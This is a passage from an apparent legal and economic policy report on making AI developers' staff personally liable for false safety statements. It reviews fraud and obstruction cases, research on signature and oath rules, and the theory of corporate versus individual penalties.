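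If a federal agency were investigating the developer in the invented case, and the developer had a duty to tell the agency about the skipped tests, a head of safety who arranged to hide them could be guilty on this theory. The engineer who only kept quiet would be much harder to convict, because prosecutors would have to show that the engineer meant to obstruct the investigation. This obstruction law would apply to neither of them without a pending investigation. Misprision requires an underlying felony, so it would not apply to skipped tests, but it could apply to concealing the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

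The court issued its amended opinion on November 12, 2025. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether jurors must find a specific link between a defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands.

### Albert Saniger and the automated shopping app

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a start-up that promoted its app as a "universal shopping cart" for buying from any online shop. Prosecutors accuse him of telling investors that AI completed the purchases when people in the Philippines and Romania made them, as Morris (2025) reported in Fortune. The indictment put the app's automation rate at "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. Nate later created bots for some purchases but used them alongside its human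 workers, according to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

In April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC filed a civil suit over the same claims, which it alleged had helped him raise over $42 million between 2019 and 2022 (SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025)). No plea or verdict has come to light since, and he is presumed innocent.

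If the allegations are right, the claim was easy to check, because the company could count how many orders its software had completed without human help. The gap between almost all and almost none is too wide to be a rounding error, so the dispute would be over what Saniger told investors and whether he had seen the figures. Claims about AI safety are seldom so far from the truth. For example, a company might have run ten of the twelve tests it said it ran.

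### Timothy Brown and the security statement on SolarWinds' website

SolarWinds, a software company, announced in December 2020 that hackers had tampered with one of its products. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud and internal control failures. The SEC alleged that they had hidden known security weaknesses since at least the company's October 2018 stock listing (SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023)). It did not sue anyone above Brown. Brown and the company denied the charges.

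Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on July 18, 2024, but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over the Security Statement, a page for customers on SolarWinds' website. SolarWinds said there, among other things, that it limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had far more access than they needed and that the company often ignored its own password rules.

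At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud. The claims about access and passwords were specific enough to be proved false. They were also material, because customers connected SolarWinds software to their own networks, so poor security could threaten its sales. As evidence of Brown's knowledge, the SEC cited his internal presentations, including one in which he had warned that access to critical systems and data was inappropriate. The SEC also alleged that he had approved the Security Statement, which vouched for controls he had criticised internally, and sent it to customers.

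The defendants objected that the page was for customers, not investors. The objection didn't defeat the claim, because anyone, including investors, could read the page, and it had stayed online after the stock listing. Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* warns companies that language drafted for customers can lead to securities claims once it is on a public website.

Engelmayer rejected the claims over SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts, where the company described its commitment to security in general terms. Courts call such language puffery and assume that reasonable investors don't rely on it. He also rejected the claims over the company's formal risk warnings, which he thought had disclosed the danger well enough.

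The case never reached trial. On July 2, 2025, the parties told the court that they had agreed to a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve. On November 20 they instead filed an agreement to dismiss the case with prejudice, which bars the SEC from suing again over the same conduct. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) cites the 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion as reasons, and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the parties did not explain what had changed since July. The SEC's leadership had changed since it sued.

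So no court decided whether the Security Statement was false or whether Brown knew it. The 2024 ruling still stands, and other judges may follow it but don't have to.

### Why the website ruling matters for safety frameworks

Of the five cases, Brown's is the most similar to one about a false claim in a safety framework or model report. The Security Statement was a public account of how a company managed a technical risk. No law prescribed its contents, and investors weren't its main audience. The same is true of much of what AI developers publish, although state laws now require some of it.

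SolarWinds posted its statement before it sold shares to the public and left it up afterwards. An AI developer may likewise go public with years of frameworks and system cards still on its website. If one of these documents says a safeguard is still running when it isn't, the company can't assume the description is harmless to investors just because it was written for safety researchers. OpenAI is not exempt just because it has no public listing, since the fraud laws also cover private share sales. That is why the SEC could sue Saniger over Nate.

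The ruling also suggests that specific factual claims, such as "We ran all twelve tests before release", create the most risk. A general statement like "We take safety extremely seriously" is probably puffery. A promise to run tests on future models falls in between. It would normally be fraudulent only if the company did not intend to keep it or already knew that it couldn't.

Securities fraud requires less proof of a guilty mind than the nuclear rule does, because the SEC can win by proving recklessness. A head of safety who ignored earlier false summaries could therefore be liable without knowing that this one was false. The SEC doesn't have to prove that any investor read the page, but it would have to show that the missing tests mattered to investors. That may be harder than with SolarWinds, whose customers bought its products partly because they trusted its security.

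Liability may also depend on who controls the text. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only a person or company with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under the main securities fraud rule, so the engineer who typed "complete" into an internal summary did not make the sentence in the model report. But in *Lorenzo* (2019), the Court held that someone who knowingly sends investors another person's false statement, intending to deceive them, can be liable for fraud. The SEC can also sue people who knowingly or recklessly give substantial help to a fraud. These rules cover more of the people who prepare a model report, but only those who had the required state of mind.

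### What counted as evidence of knowledge

| Accused | Main evidence of knowledge | Who made the statement | Superiors charged? | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | His admission in court, and the design of the software | Colleagues, in meetings with regulators | Yes | Environmental regulators and car buyers |
| Forkner | A chat with a colleague | Forkner | No | Aviation safety regulator |
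| Sullivan | Team messages and the non-disclosure agreement | Uber, with his approval | No | Consumer-protection regulator |
| Brown | His internal presentations | SolarWinds, allegedly with his approval | No | Customers and investors |
| Saniger | The alleged automation rate | Saniger, allegedly | He ran the company | Investors |

Both convictions involved something made to mislead. Liang's team designed software that behaved differently during testing, and Sullivan helped draft an agreement that left out the theft of data. Either would be hard to do by accident. Forkner's chat was much weaker evidence of intent to mislead, because an honest person who had just discovered a surprising change might have written the same thing.

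In the invented case, an email to the head of safety about the missing tests would be useful evidence, but the head of safety could say they had misread or forgotten it. An instruction to delete the two tests from the list of planned ones would be much harder to explain innocently. When a law requires proof of actual knowledge, cover-ups will therefore tend to be easier to prove than false statements that people let stand.

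Brown's presentations raise a different problem. A security chief's job includes telling colleagues what is wrong, so a good one will write many documents that look bad next to a cheerful public statement. If such documents are the main evidence of what staff knew, staff have a reason to write less down. But a company could also avoid the contradiction by changing the public statement, and Brown's warnings would have done him little harm if the website had been accurate.

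Only Liang's conviction was for deceiving regulators who protect health or the environment. The cases against Forkner, Brown and Saniger all relied on fraud laws, which are mainly about money, and Sullivan's conviction depended on an investigation already under way. A lie about AI safety that endangered the public without misleading investors or a federal agency could fall outside all these laws.

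A defendant could be convicted without having written the false statement, and writing it did not guarantee a conviction. Liang went to prison for his part in a scheme in which other people gave the assurances, whereas Forkner had dealt with the FAA himself and was acquitted. Seniority did not bring more charges either. After Liang agreed to cooperate, prosecutors charged his superiors, but at Boeing, Uber and SolarWinds the authorities charged nobody above the accused.

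### How prosecutors choose cases

These cases can't show how often people misdescribe their technology. Prosecutors and regulators can act only once they learn that a statement was false, and that often takes an accident or an outsider. Independent researchers measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road. According to prosecutors, the FAA learned how much MCAS had changed after a crash. Uber's new chief executive disclosed the company's breach. A false claim about a test that nobody repeats, for a model that never causes visible harm, could go unnoticed forever.

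Authorities then choose which cases to bring, and they tend to prefer those with clear documents, large losses or a defendant who will plead guilty, so the people they charge are not representative of everyone who has made a false statement. The outcomes are also hard to generalise from without knowing how many serious misstatements companies made in these years. Two convictions would look like fairly strict enforcement if there had been ten, but would mean that almost everyone escaped punishment if there had been a thousand.

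Prosecutors also choose which people at a company to charge. Forkner's lawyers complained that the case against him was selective, according to Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco*. His acquittal doesn't prove that someone else was guilty. But a senior manager who asks for good news in person may leave no written record, unlike a technical specialist who writes to the regulator under their own name.

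Enforcement priorities also change. The SEC sued Brown in 2023 and dropped the case in 2025 without saying whether his conduct was proper. A regulator would learn more about how common false statements are by comparing a random sample of model reports with the underlying test logs than by bringing any number of prosecutions.

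## Studies of whether a signature makes statements more accurate

Certification laws are based on the assumption that people make more accurate statements when they must sign them. The evidence is mixed, and the best-known experiment in favour of signing used fabricated data. Some of the evidence comes from share prices and company accounts after governments introduced signature rules, and some from experiments in which people could earn money by lying.

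### The 2002 order to swear to company accounts

On June 27, 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to certify their recent accounts under oath or explain why they could not. About 690 of the companies had to respond by August 14. If investors had doubted the accounts and believed the oaths, a company's shares should have risen when its officers signed.

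In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied 688 companies with the August deadline and called certification a "non-event". Share prices did not react significantly when officers signed, or when the deadline passed and some had not. Haslem's explanation, reported by Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*, was that investors had already worked out which companies to trust. The companies that failed to certify were in bankruptcy or had well-publicised accounting problems, so investors learned little from a missing oath.

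*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) studied the same order and found that shares in companies that certified by August 14 did better than expected on average. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about trading with people who knew more. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively, or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

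In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2006) looked only at banks, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. The May 2005 draft covers 40 of them. For each bank, Hirtle worked out how its shares usually moved with an index of bank shares, then calculated the "abnormal return" by subtracting the expected movement from the actual one on the day its officers signed. If a bank's shares rose 2 per cent when the expected rise was 1 per cent, the abnormal return was 1 per cent.

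On the days banks signed, their shares returned an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent more than expected, which could easily have been chance. But the first two banks signed on July 31, and shares in the others rose that day too, by 0.45 to 0.75 per cent more than expected. Hirtle reasoned that investors took the first signatures as a sign that the remaining banks would also sign, and added the two gains together.

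| When the bank signed | Abnormal return on its signing day | Signing day and July 31 combined |
|---|---|---|
| By August 9 | 0.8% to 1.0% | 1.4% to 2.0% |
| August 12 or 13 | No consistent gain | 0.3% to 0.7%, at best marginally significant |
| August 14 | No consistent gain | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| All banks | 0.2% to 0.3%, not significant | 0.85% to 1.0% |

For a bank worth $10 billion, the combined gain would be about $100 million. Much of the gain came on July 31, so any other good news for large banks that day could have produced it. Hirtle checked for this by looking at the 25 next-largest banks, which were too small for the order to cover, and found no significant gain. The result also held for 15 banks that had not filed a quarterly report on the day they signed. Banks with more hard-to-value business loans gained more, as did banks whose debt ratings differed between agencies.

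### Why the market studies disagree

The oath may have mattered only where investors had real doubts about a company's accounts. An average over hundreds of companies whose accounts investors already trusted could hide small gains at opaque banks and suspect companies. Who signs may also matter. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, proposed that investors judge a certificate's credibility partly by the chief executive's background.

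This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Chang and colleagues found an average gain among companies in general. The choice of method must account for some of it. Griffin (2003) and his co-author David Lont, who studied the order at the same time, criticised an early version of the work by Bhattacharya and colleagues on four grounds:

- It compared companies that had signed with companies that had not, although many of the latter were only late. The first group's signatures could already have moved the second group's shares, as Hirtle believed had happened with the banks.
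- Its measure of normal price swings included days around the certification itself. If prices were unusually volatile on those days, the benchmark was too high and could hide an effect.
- It did not separate certification from profit announcements, some of which fell on the dates it tested.
- It looked partly for an average rise or fall, although certification might be good news for one company and bad news for another.

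Griffin and Lont compared the size of price movements, whether up or down, with movements around the same companies' filings in earlier years. Prices moved more than usual when the SEC's order took effect, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and when companies made their first certificates public. These larger movements do not mean that investors trusted the accounts more. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin attributed them to uncertainty about the cost of certification, and he thought investors in smaller companies were more uncertain.

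The signing dates were also somewhat unclear. Griffin and Lont counted 631 companies that met the August deadline, but only 334 certificates satisfied the SEC's requirements by the end of the next day. The rest needed more information or analysis, so investors may not have known exactly when a company had complied.

Share prices reflect what investors believe, so if an oath makes a false account more convincing, they rise just as they would for a true one. The 2002 order also came during a scandal, when it was somewhat uncertain who would sign. Officers now certify every quarter, and because almost all of them sign, investors learn little from a signature.

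Some evidence suggests that the effect on the banks lasted. Hirtle found that over the following year or so, financial analysts' profit forecasts converged more for the certifying banks than for the smaller banks, possibly because certification had made the certifying banks' reports more reliable. But by then Sarbanes-Oxley had extended certification to the smaller banks too, so the comparison was no longer between banks that certified and banks that did not.

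### Do certified accounts contain fewer errors?

Researchers studying whether signatures improve accuracy can rarely tell directly whether a profit figure is honest, so they search the accounts for patterns that manipulation tends to leave.

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, some companies voluntarily included a certificate from their top officers. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that these companies were less likely to inflate their profits. Honest officers may have been more willing to volunteer, in which case the certificate identified honest companies but did not make them more honest. Once a law requires every company to sign, a signature no longer distinguishes the honest ones, so the requirement can improve accuracy only by changing what less honest companies do.

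India offers a slightly better test of a compulsory rule. Managers whose profit falls just short of a round number have a reason to round it up, for example by reporting 2.0 billion rupees when the true figure is 1.98 billion. If many do so, the second digit of reported profits will be zero too often and nine too rarely. Research published in 2025 found this pattern in annual profits before India's Companies Act of 2013 made certification of annual accounts compulsory, but no significant sign of it afterwards. Quarterly profits, which officers did not have to certify, showed no improvement.

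The contrast between annual and quarterly figures is hard to explain by a general improvement in Indian business ethics, which should have affected both. But the Act also changed the rules for auditors, who examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, so better audits could have produced the same result. American studies face a similar problem, because Sarbanes-Oxley introduced officer certification along with a new audit regulator, checks on internal controls and longer prison sentences.

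### Signing the audit in Britain

Rules on naming auditors are easier to study because some countries introduced them separately from officer certification. In Britain, the engagement partner, who leads a company's audit, has had to sign the audit report in their own name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Before that, partners signed only their firm's name.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British accounts before and after the change, then compared the difference with what happened in the United States and other European countries. Their main measure was based on accruals, the part of a company's profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as money that customers owe. Researchers predict a company's accruals from facts such as its sales and equipment. A large gap between the actual and predicted accruals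 may mean that managers have manipulated the profit, though it can also have innocent causes.

These unexplained accruals fell after the signature rule, and fewer companies narrowly met a profit target, according to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a later article on the American rule. In one comparison with other countries, unexplained accruals fell by a large amount, about 4 per cent of a company's assets. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more checking before they signed.

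*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) compared Britain with France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years. It found that more analysts began to follow British companies. This suggests the accounts became more useful to analysts, but it is only indirect evidence that they became more accurate.

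The British improvement is hard to credit to the signature alone. The Companies Act 2006, which required the signature, also made it a crime for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly cause an audit report to include something materially misleading. The two rules took effect at about the same time, so partners who became more careful may have been responding to the threat of prosecution. The financial crisis had also just given auditors other reasons for caution, although companies in the comparison countries went through it too.

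Blay and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced partner signatures. So the British result does not hold everywhere, even among countries with fairly similar accounting systems.

### Naming the auditor in the United States

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), first considered a signature rule in 2009. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable, as officer certification was supposed to do for executives. Audit firms replied that partners already felt accountable and that a signature would expose them to more lawsuits.

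As a compromise, the PCAOB requires the firm to name the partner on a separate form for audit reports issued from January 31, 2017. The firm must file the form within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs the report only in the firm's name.

*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) compared audits in the rule's first year with those from the year before, and reported that audits under the rule were better, cost more and finished sooner. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that year.

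In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham, Li (who had also worked on the British study) and colleagues tried to separate the rule's effect from the trend. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that the rule affected. For example, if unexplained accruals fell by 3 points at companies whose auditors had to be named and by 2 points at similar companies that the rule didn't affect, at most 1 point of the fall can be attributed to the rule.

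Their first comparison group consisted of large companies that had already identified the partner at their annual shareholder meeting and put the recording or transcript online. The second consisted of companies whose audit reports were signed in the seven months before the rule began.

| Measure | Simple before-and-after change | Compared with companies that had already named the partner | Compared with audits signed just before the rule |
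|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained accruals | Fell | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Estimated chance of misstated accounts | Fell | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Apparently wrong audit opinions on internal controls | Rose | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Audit fees | Rose | About 4% higher | No significant effect |

Even the simple comparison gave mixed results, because opinions on internal controls seemed to get worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested nine measures of audit quality, and eight showed no significant effect once they allowed for the trend. On the ninth, companies became quicker to report bad news in their profits. This result deserves some weight because it appeared with both comparison groups, though one positive result in nine could be luck.

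A result that is not significant can mean that the study was too small to detect an effect, so the researchers calculated the range of effects reasonably consistent with their data. For unexplained accruals, using the first comparison group, this range ran from a fall of 1.9 per cent of assets to a rise of 1.4 per cent. An improvement as large as Britain's 4 per cent is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

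Investors didn't seem to care much about the names either. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early research found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB published the forms.

The results may differ between Britain and the United States because British partners sign the report itself, whereas American partners are only named on a form that few investors open. Another possible reason is that American partners could already face PCAOB sanctions and private lawsuits, so the form could add less accountability. The AI laws described earlier do not penalise AI developers' staff personally for false safety statements, so a signature might change more for them than the form did for American auditors, though nobody has tested this.

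### The retracted experiment on where to sign

Laboratory experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers can decide at random who signs and often know the right answer. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end* (2012), Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people lied less when they signed a form before filling it in than when they signed it afterwards. They theorized that signing first reminds people of their moral standards before they are tempted to lie.

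In one experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores. The researchers wrote that 37 per cent of those who signed at the top of the form overstated their scores, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. They also presented data on more than 13,000 customers of a car insurer, who had to report how far they had driven. Customers who signed first appeared to report driving about 10 per cent more, although this could raise their premiums. Government agencies began to try putting the signature first because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

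In 2020 Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and the original team published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran five new experiments on the same idea with 4,559 people in total, then repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as before. Signing first made no difference in any of the six experiments. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before the original experiment began, which should not have happened if the insurer had assigned the forms at random.

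They published the insurance data with the new paper, which let outsiders examine it. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. Real drivers' mileages should cluster around typical values, but these were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, with none higher. Many starting mileages also looked like copies of other entries with a small random number added. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next month.

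Dan Ariely, the co-author who had dealt with the insurer, denied fabricating the data. In 2023 Data Colada alleged that someone had also tampered with the data from the puzzle experiment. A Harvard investigation found another co-author, Francesca Gino, responsible for research misconduct, which she denies.

Lawmakers should therefore not rely on the 2012 paper when designing a certification law. The failed replications are good evidence that moving the signature from the end of a form to the beginning doesn't make people more honest, but they don't show that signatures are useless. A signature can still give someone a reason to check the facts if they know in advance that they will have to sign. For example, an evaluation engineer who learns about the certificate before testing starts can keep a list of which tests ran.

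### Honesty oaths in a tax game

An oath spells out a promise to be honest, which a signature line may not. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran by far the largest test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024). They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States through a website for paid research. In the study's game, people earned real money, reported their income and paid tax on what they reported, so they could keep more by reporting less.

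The researchers asked 44 experts to propose and select oaths. They tested 21 versions, including a basic one for comparison, and had another group take no oath. With roughly 1,000 people per group, they could detect fairly small effects. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

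This is the best evidence that a formal promise can reduce lying. But the effect depends on the wording, and neither the experts nor ordinary people predicted which oaths would work best. A regulator that drafts a certificate without testing it could easily choose wording that doesn't work.

The game differed from a company in ways that could make oaths seem more or less effective than they would be at work. The participants had little money at stake and no boss who wanted a particular answer. An engineer whose honest report would delay a major release is under much more pressure, which a promise might not overcome. But nobody in the game could be sacked or prosecuted for breaking the oath, and those threats might strengthen a certificate's effect.

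The participants also knew their own income, so the only question was whether they would report it. In the invented case of the twelve tests, the chief executive may sincerely believe that all of them ran. In that case, an oath would help only if it led the chief executive to ask for evidence, or if the engineer who knew about the two missing tests also had to take it.

### Testing signatures on model reports

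None of these studies involved engineers describing the risks of an AI model. The audit studies come closest, since an auditor, like an evaluation engineer, checks technical work and passes a conclusion to people who can't easily verify it. But auditors work to shared standards, which AI developers lack. A signature might make an engineer more careful about whether a test ran without making the test better at detecting danger.

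A developer could run a direct experiment by randomly choosing half of its evaluation teams to sign an item-by-item statement about their tests, while the other half submit their results as usual. Outside reviewers who didn't know which teams had signed would then compare both sets of claims with the logs. The choice would have to be random because the most careful teams might otherwise volunteer to sign, as honest companies may have done with voluntary certificates.

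An experiment to test whether signing makes claims more accurate would require checking many claims. If 10 per cent of unsigned claims were wrong and signing cut that to 5 per cent, reviewers would have to check over 400 claims in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would have to check more if one careless team produced many of the errors.

The reviewers would also have to count what the teams left out, because a team that has to sign might make vaguer claims. Its report would then contain fewer false claims, but a regulator would learn less from it.

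## Economic and legal theory on punishing the person as well as the company

Current AI laws leave companies to deal with employees who cause false statements, and there is a reasonable economic argument for this. A company that has to pay for all the harm its staff cause will want them to be careful. It also knows more than a prosecutor about who did what, and can cut a bonus or dismiss someone without proving anything in court. But the argument fails if the company can't punish its staff severely enough, if its own penalty is too small to change its behavior, or if looking for wrongdoing makes it more likely to be penalized.

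### How far a company can punish its own staff

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, examined the argument with a model of accidents at work. In their example, a careless employee has a 4 per cent chance of causing $500,000 of harm, and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 in effort but cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worthwhile.

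The company pays for any harm, and the worst it can do to the employee is withhold the year's wages. Workers will take the job only if they can expect $30,000 after the cost of their effort. For a careful worker, that means a wage of $32,323, paid only if there is no accident. But at that wage a careless worker can expect $31,030, or $1,030 more than a careful one. So workers are careless, even though the company pays for the harm and would much prefer them to be careful.

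Polinsky and Shavell then add a $100,000 fine that only the state can collect, since it can jail people who don't pay. The wage has to rise to $33,333 to cover the risk of the fine, but a careless worker can now expect only $28,000, so workers take care. The company's expected cost per worker, including harm, falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

AI companies can withhold more than a year's ordinary wages, especially from staff with valuable shares. But no employee could repay the damage from a catastrophe, and a dismissed AI engineer may find another job quickly. Polinsky and Shavell add that people who work in teams may expect to escape blame altogether, which weakens the company's threats further.

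Their model covers carelessness, which costs the company money. But a company may profit from a false safety statement, so it also needs a reason to want its statements to be true.

### A $1 million fine against a $40 million gain

Suppose that in the invented case the false sentence about the twelve tests lets the company release its model two weeks early, which earns it an extra $40 million in profit. Suppose also that the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the falsehood and winning a penalty. California, New York and Illinois all cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. At that maximum, the company's expected penalty is 10 per cent of $1 million, or $100,000, and its gain is 400 times as large.

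Better detection alone would not solve this, because even if the authorities caught every false statement, the company would pay a $1 million fine and gain $40 million. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make lying unprofitable.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, would base the fine on the harm to other people divided by the chance of detection. If skipping the two tests added a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $100 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would be $1 billion.

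The company may lose more than the fine. If exposure would also cost it $500 million in lost customers and lawsuits, its expected loss would be just over $50 million and the lie would no longer be profitable. A loss that large is plausible for a false claim about data security, which customers care about, but less plausible for a skipped test of biological-weapons risk, because most of the potential victims are not customers.

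In principle, the remedy for low company fines is to raise them, not to punish individuals. But legislatures may not agree to higher fines, as California's cut to SB 53's maximum fine suggests. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) argue that prison may be a second-best alternative when legal limits keep fines too low. Higher fines also have a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A proposal on the legal site Lawfare lists this "judgment-proof problem" among the main reasons frontier AI companies underinvest in safety.

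### Why a company may avoid looking

A company that wanted accurate statements could pay someone to compare every test summary with the logs. Arlen and Kraakman give an example of why it might not. Without monitoring, five employees do something wrong and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of catching each, so the company expects one penalty. With monitoring, only three do something wrong, but the chance of catching each rises to one in two, partly because the authorities can obtain the company's own records. The company then expects one and a half penalties, plus the cost of monitoring.

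In this example, monitoring prevents two wrongs but leaves the company worse off. A bigger fine makes this problem worse because it widens the gap between the two expected penalties.

Arlen and Kraakman's preferred remedy is a high penalty with a substantial discount for companies that monitor, investigate and report. SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements works a little like this, because routine checks help a company qualify for it. But SB 53's maximum penalty is only $1 million, which leaves little room for a discount. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties could also backfire, because the threat of destroying a professional firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, may discourage monitoring inside it.

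More recently, Arlen and Kornhauser argue that companies should get substantial rewards for reporting their own misconduct and identifying the people responsible. They want to keep company liability because authorities rarely detect corporate crime without companies' help, and because companies shape the pay and working conditions that lead staff to break the law. The theory therefore supports penalizing individuals as well as companies, and gives little support to replacing one with the other.

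### Adding a personal fine and a bar

Suppose that the head of safety knows about the missing tests and will get a $200,000 bonus if the model comes out on time. Suppose also that a new law lets a regulator fine anyone who knowingly makes a false safety statement $250,000 and bar them for five years from safety and management jobs at large AI developers. The head of safety would earn $600,000 a year less elsewhere, so the bar would cost them $3 million.

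| Penalty | Cost if caught | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fine | $1 million | $100,000 | $40 million for the company |
| Personal fine | $250,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 for the head of safety |
| Five-year bar | $3 million | $300,000 | $200,000 for the head of safety |

The fine alone would not make lying unprofitable for the head of safety, but the bar would. That result depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Proving what a person knew is harder than proving that a statement was false. If that difficulty cut the chance to 5 per cent, the expected cost of the fine and the bar together would be $162,500, and lying would be profitable again. If the engineer's testimony raised the chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost would be $650,000.

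A founder who owns 2 per cent of the company gains $800,000 from the early release and may not need another job. Deterring this founder would require a much larger fine or the threat of prison.

### Indemnity and insurance

A company can often cancel the effect of a personal fine by reimbursing the person who was fined. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* lets companies repay their officers and employees for legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware.

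According to a stock filing by the timeshare company HGV, the person must have acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. Someone proven to have lied should fail that test. But a conviction does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith, and many cases settle without anyone admitting wrongdoing.

Insurance can cover some losses that a company has no power to repay its staff. The clause in PropertyCasualty360's *Sample Delaware Indemnification Provision* (2008) lets a company buy such insurance. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) cites a survey in which 98 per cent of US companies with more than 500 shareholders had insurance for directors and officers. State laws exclude wilful crimes from such cover, but Mullin and Snyder cite a legal scholar who argues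 that companies can get round the exclusion because they don't have to report the payments to the government.

In the example, promising to repay the head of safety's fine would cost the company an expected $25,000, which is tiny compared with $40 million. The bar is harder to undo, because neither the company nor an insurer can give the head of safety the job back. The company could promise to make up the lost salary, but this would be strong evidence of a deliberate lie.

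A company could offset the bar more safely by offering a larger bonus for releasing on time, because nobody would have to mention lying. A $500,000 bonus would exceed the $325,000 expected cost of the fine and the bar. Letting the regulator take back the bonus would add only $50,000 to the expected cost, so a law that relies on a bar also needs a good chance of detection.

The Securities and Exchange Commission has required defendants to give up indemnity in some settlements, but Mullin and Snyder found that a general ban on indemnity usually hurts honest companies more than dishonest ones. This is because authorities sometimes penalise innocent people, and employees who have to bear that risk alone will want more pay. However, their model assumes the government can set fines as high as it needs to, which a $1 million limit prevents. They also found that a ban can help authorities get evidence,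 because an engineer who has to pay a fine personally has more reason to testify against the company in return for a smaller one.

### People may say less and write less down

Critics of SB 53 have already raised the worry that people who fear punishment for false statements can say nothing instead. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require anyone to discuss it in interviews or blog posts, so silence is the safest course in those settings. Personal liability would strengthen the incentive to stay silent, because an employee gains little from speaking candidly on a podcast and could lose a career over it.

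A duty to disclose solves part of the problem. Large developers in California have to publish frameworks and model reports, so they can't avoid the subject entirely, and requiring these documents to cover more would leave less room for silence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the current secrecy about testing makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish who should be liable. But it would be unreasonable to require researchers to give interviews. The better way to protect voluntary speech is to punish only people who know that what they are saying is false.

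A knowledge requirement also gives staff a reason to write less down. Ginsberg predicted the opposite, that officers would document too much, but that prediction concerned a rule against deliberate ignorance, which would make managers want records showing they had checked. If the law punishes only actual knowledge, a lack of records protects honest and dishonest managers alike. Requiring companies to keep their test logs, as New York requires financial firms to keep cybersecurity records, would weaken that protection.

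### Blame may fall on junior staff

Coffee (2022) argues that the threat of punishment deters executives, but that the most senior are much harder to identify and prosecute. He sees company liability as important because it pushes companies to monitor their staff and turn in those responsible. The same incentive could produce scapegoats, because a company that can earn leniency by naming a culprit would probably rather name an evaluation engineer than its chief executive.

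Requiring senior people to sign helps only if they vouch for something they did themselves. In the invented case, the chief executive could point to the summary marked "complete". That excuse would be much weaker if they had also certified that someone independent had compared the summary with the logs.

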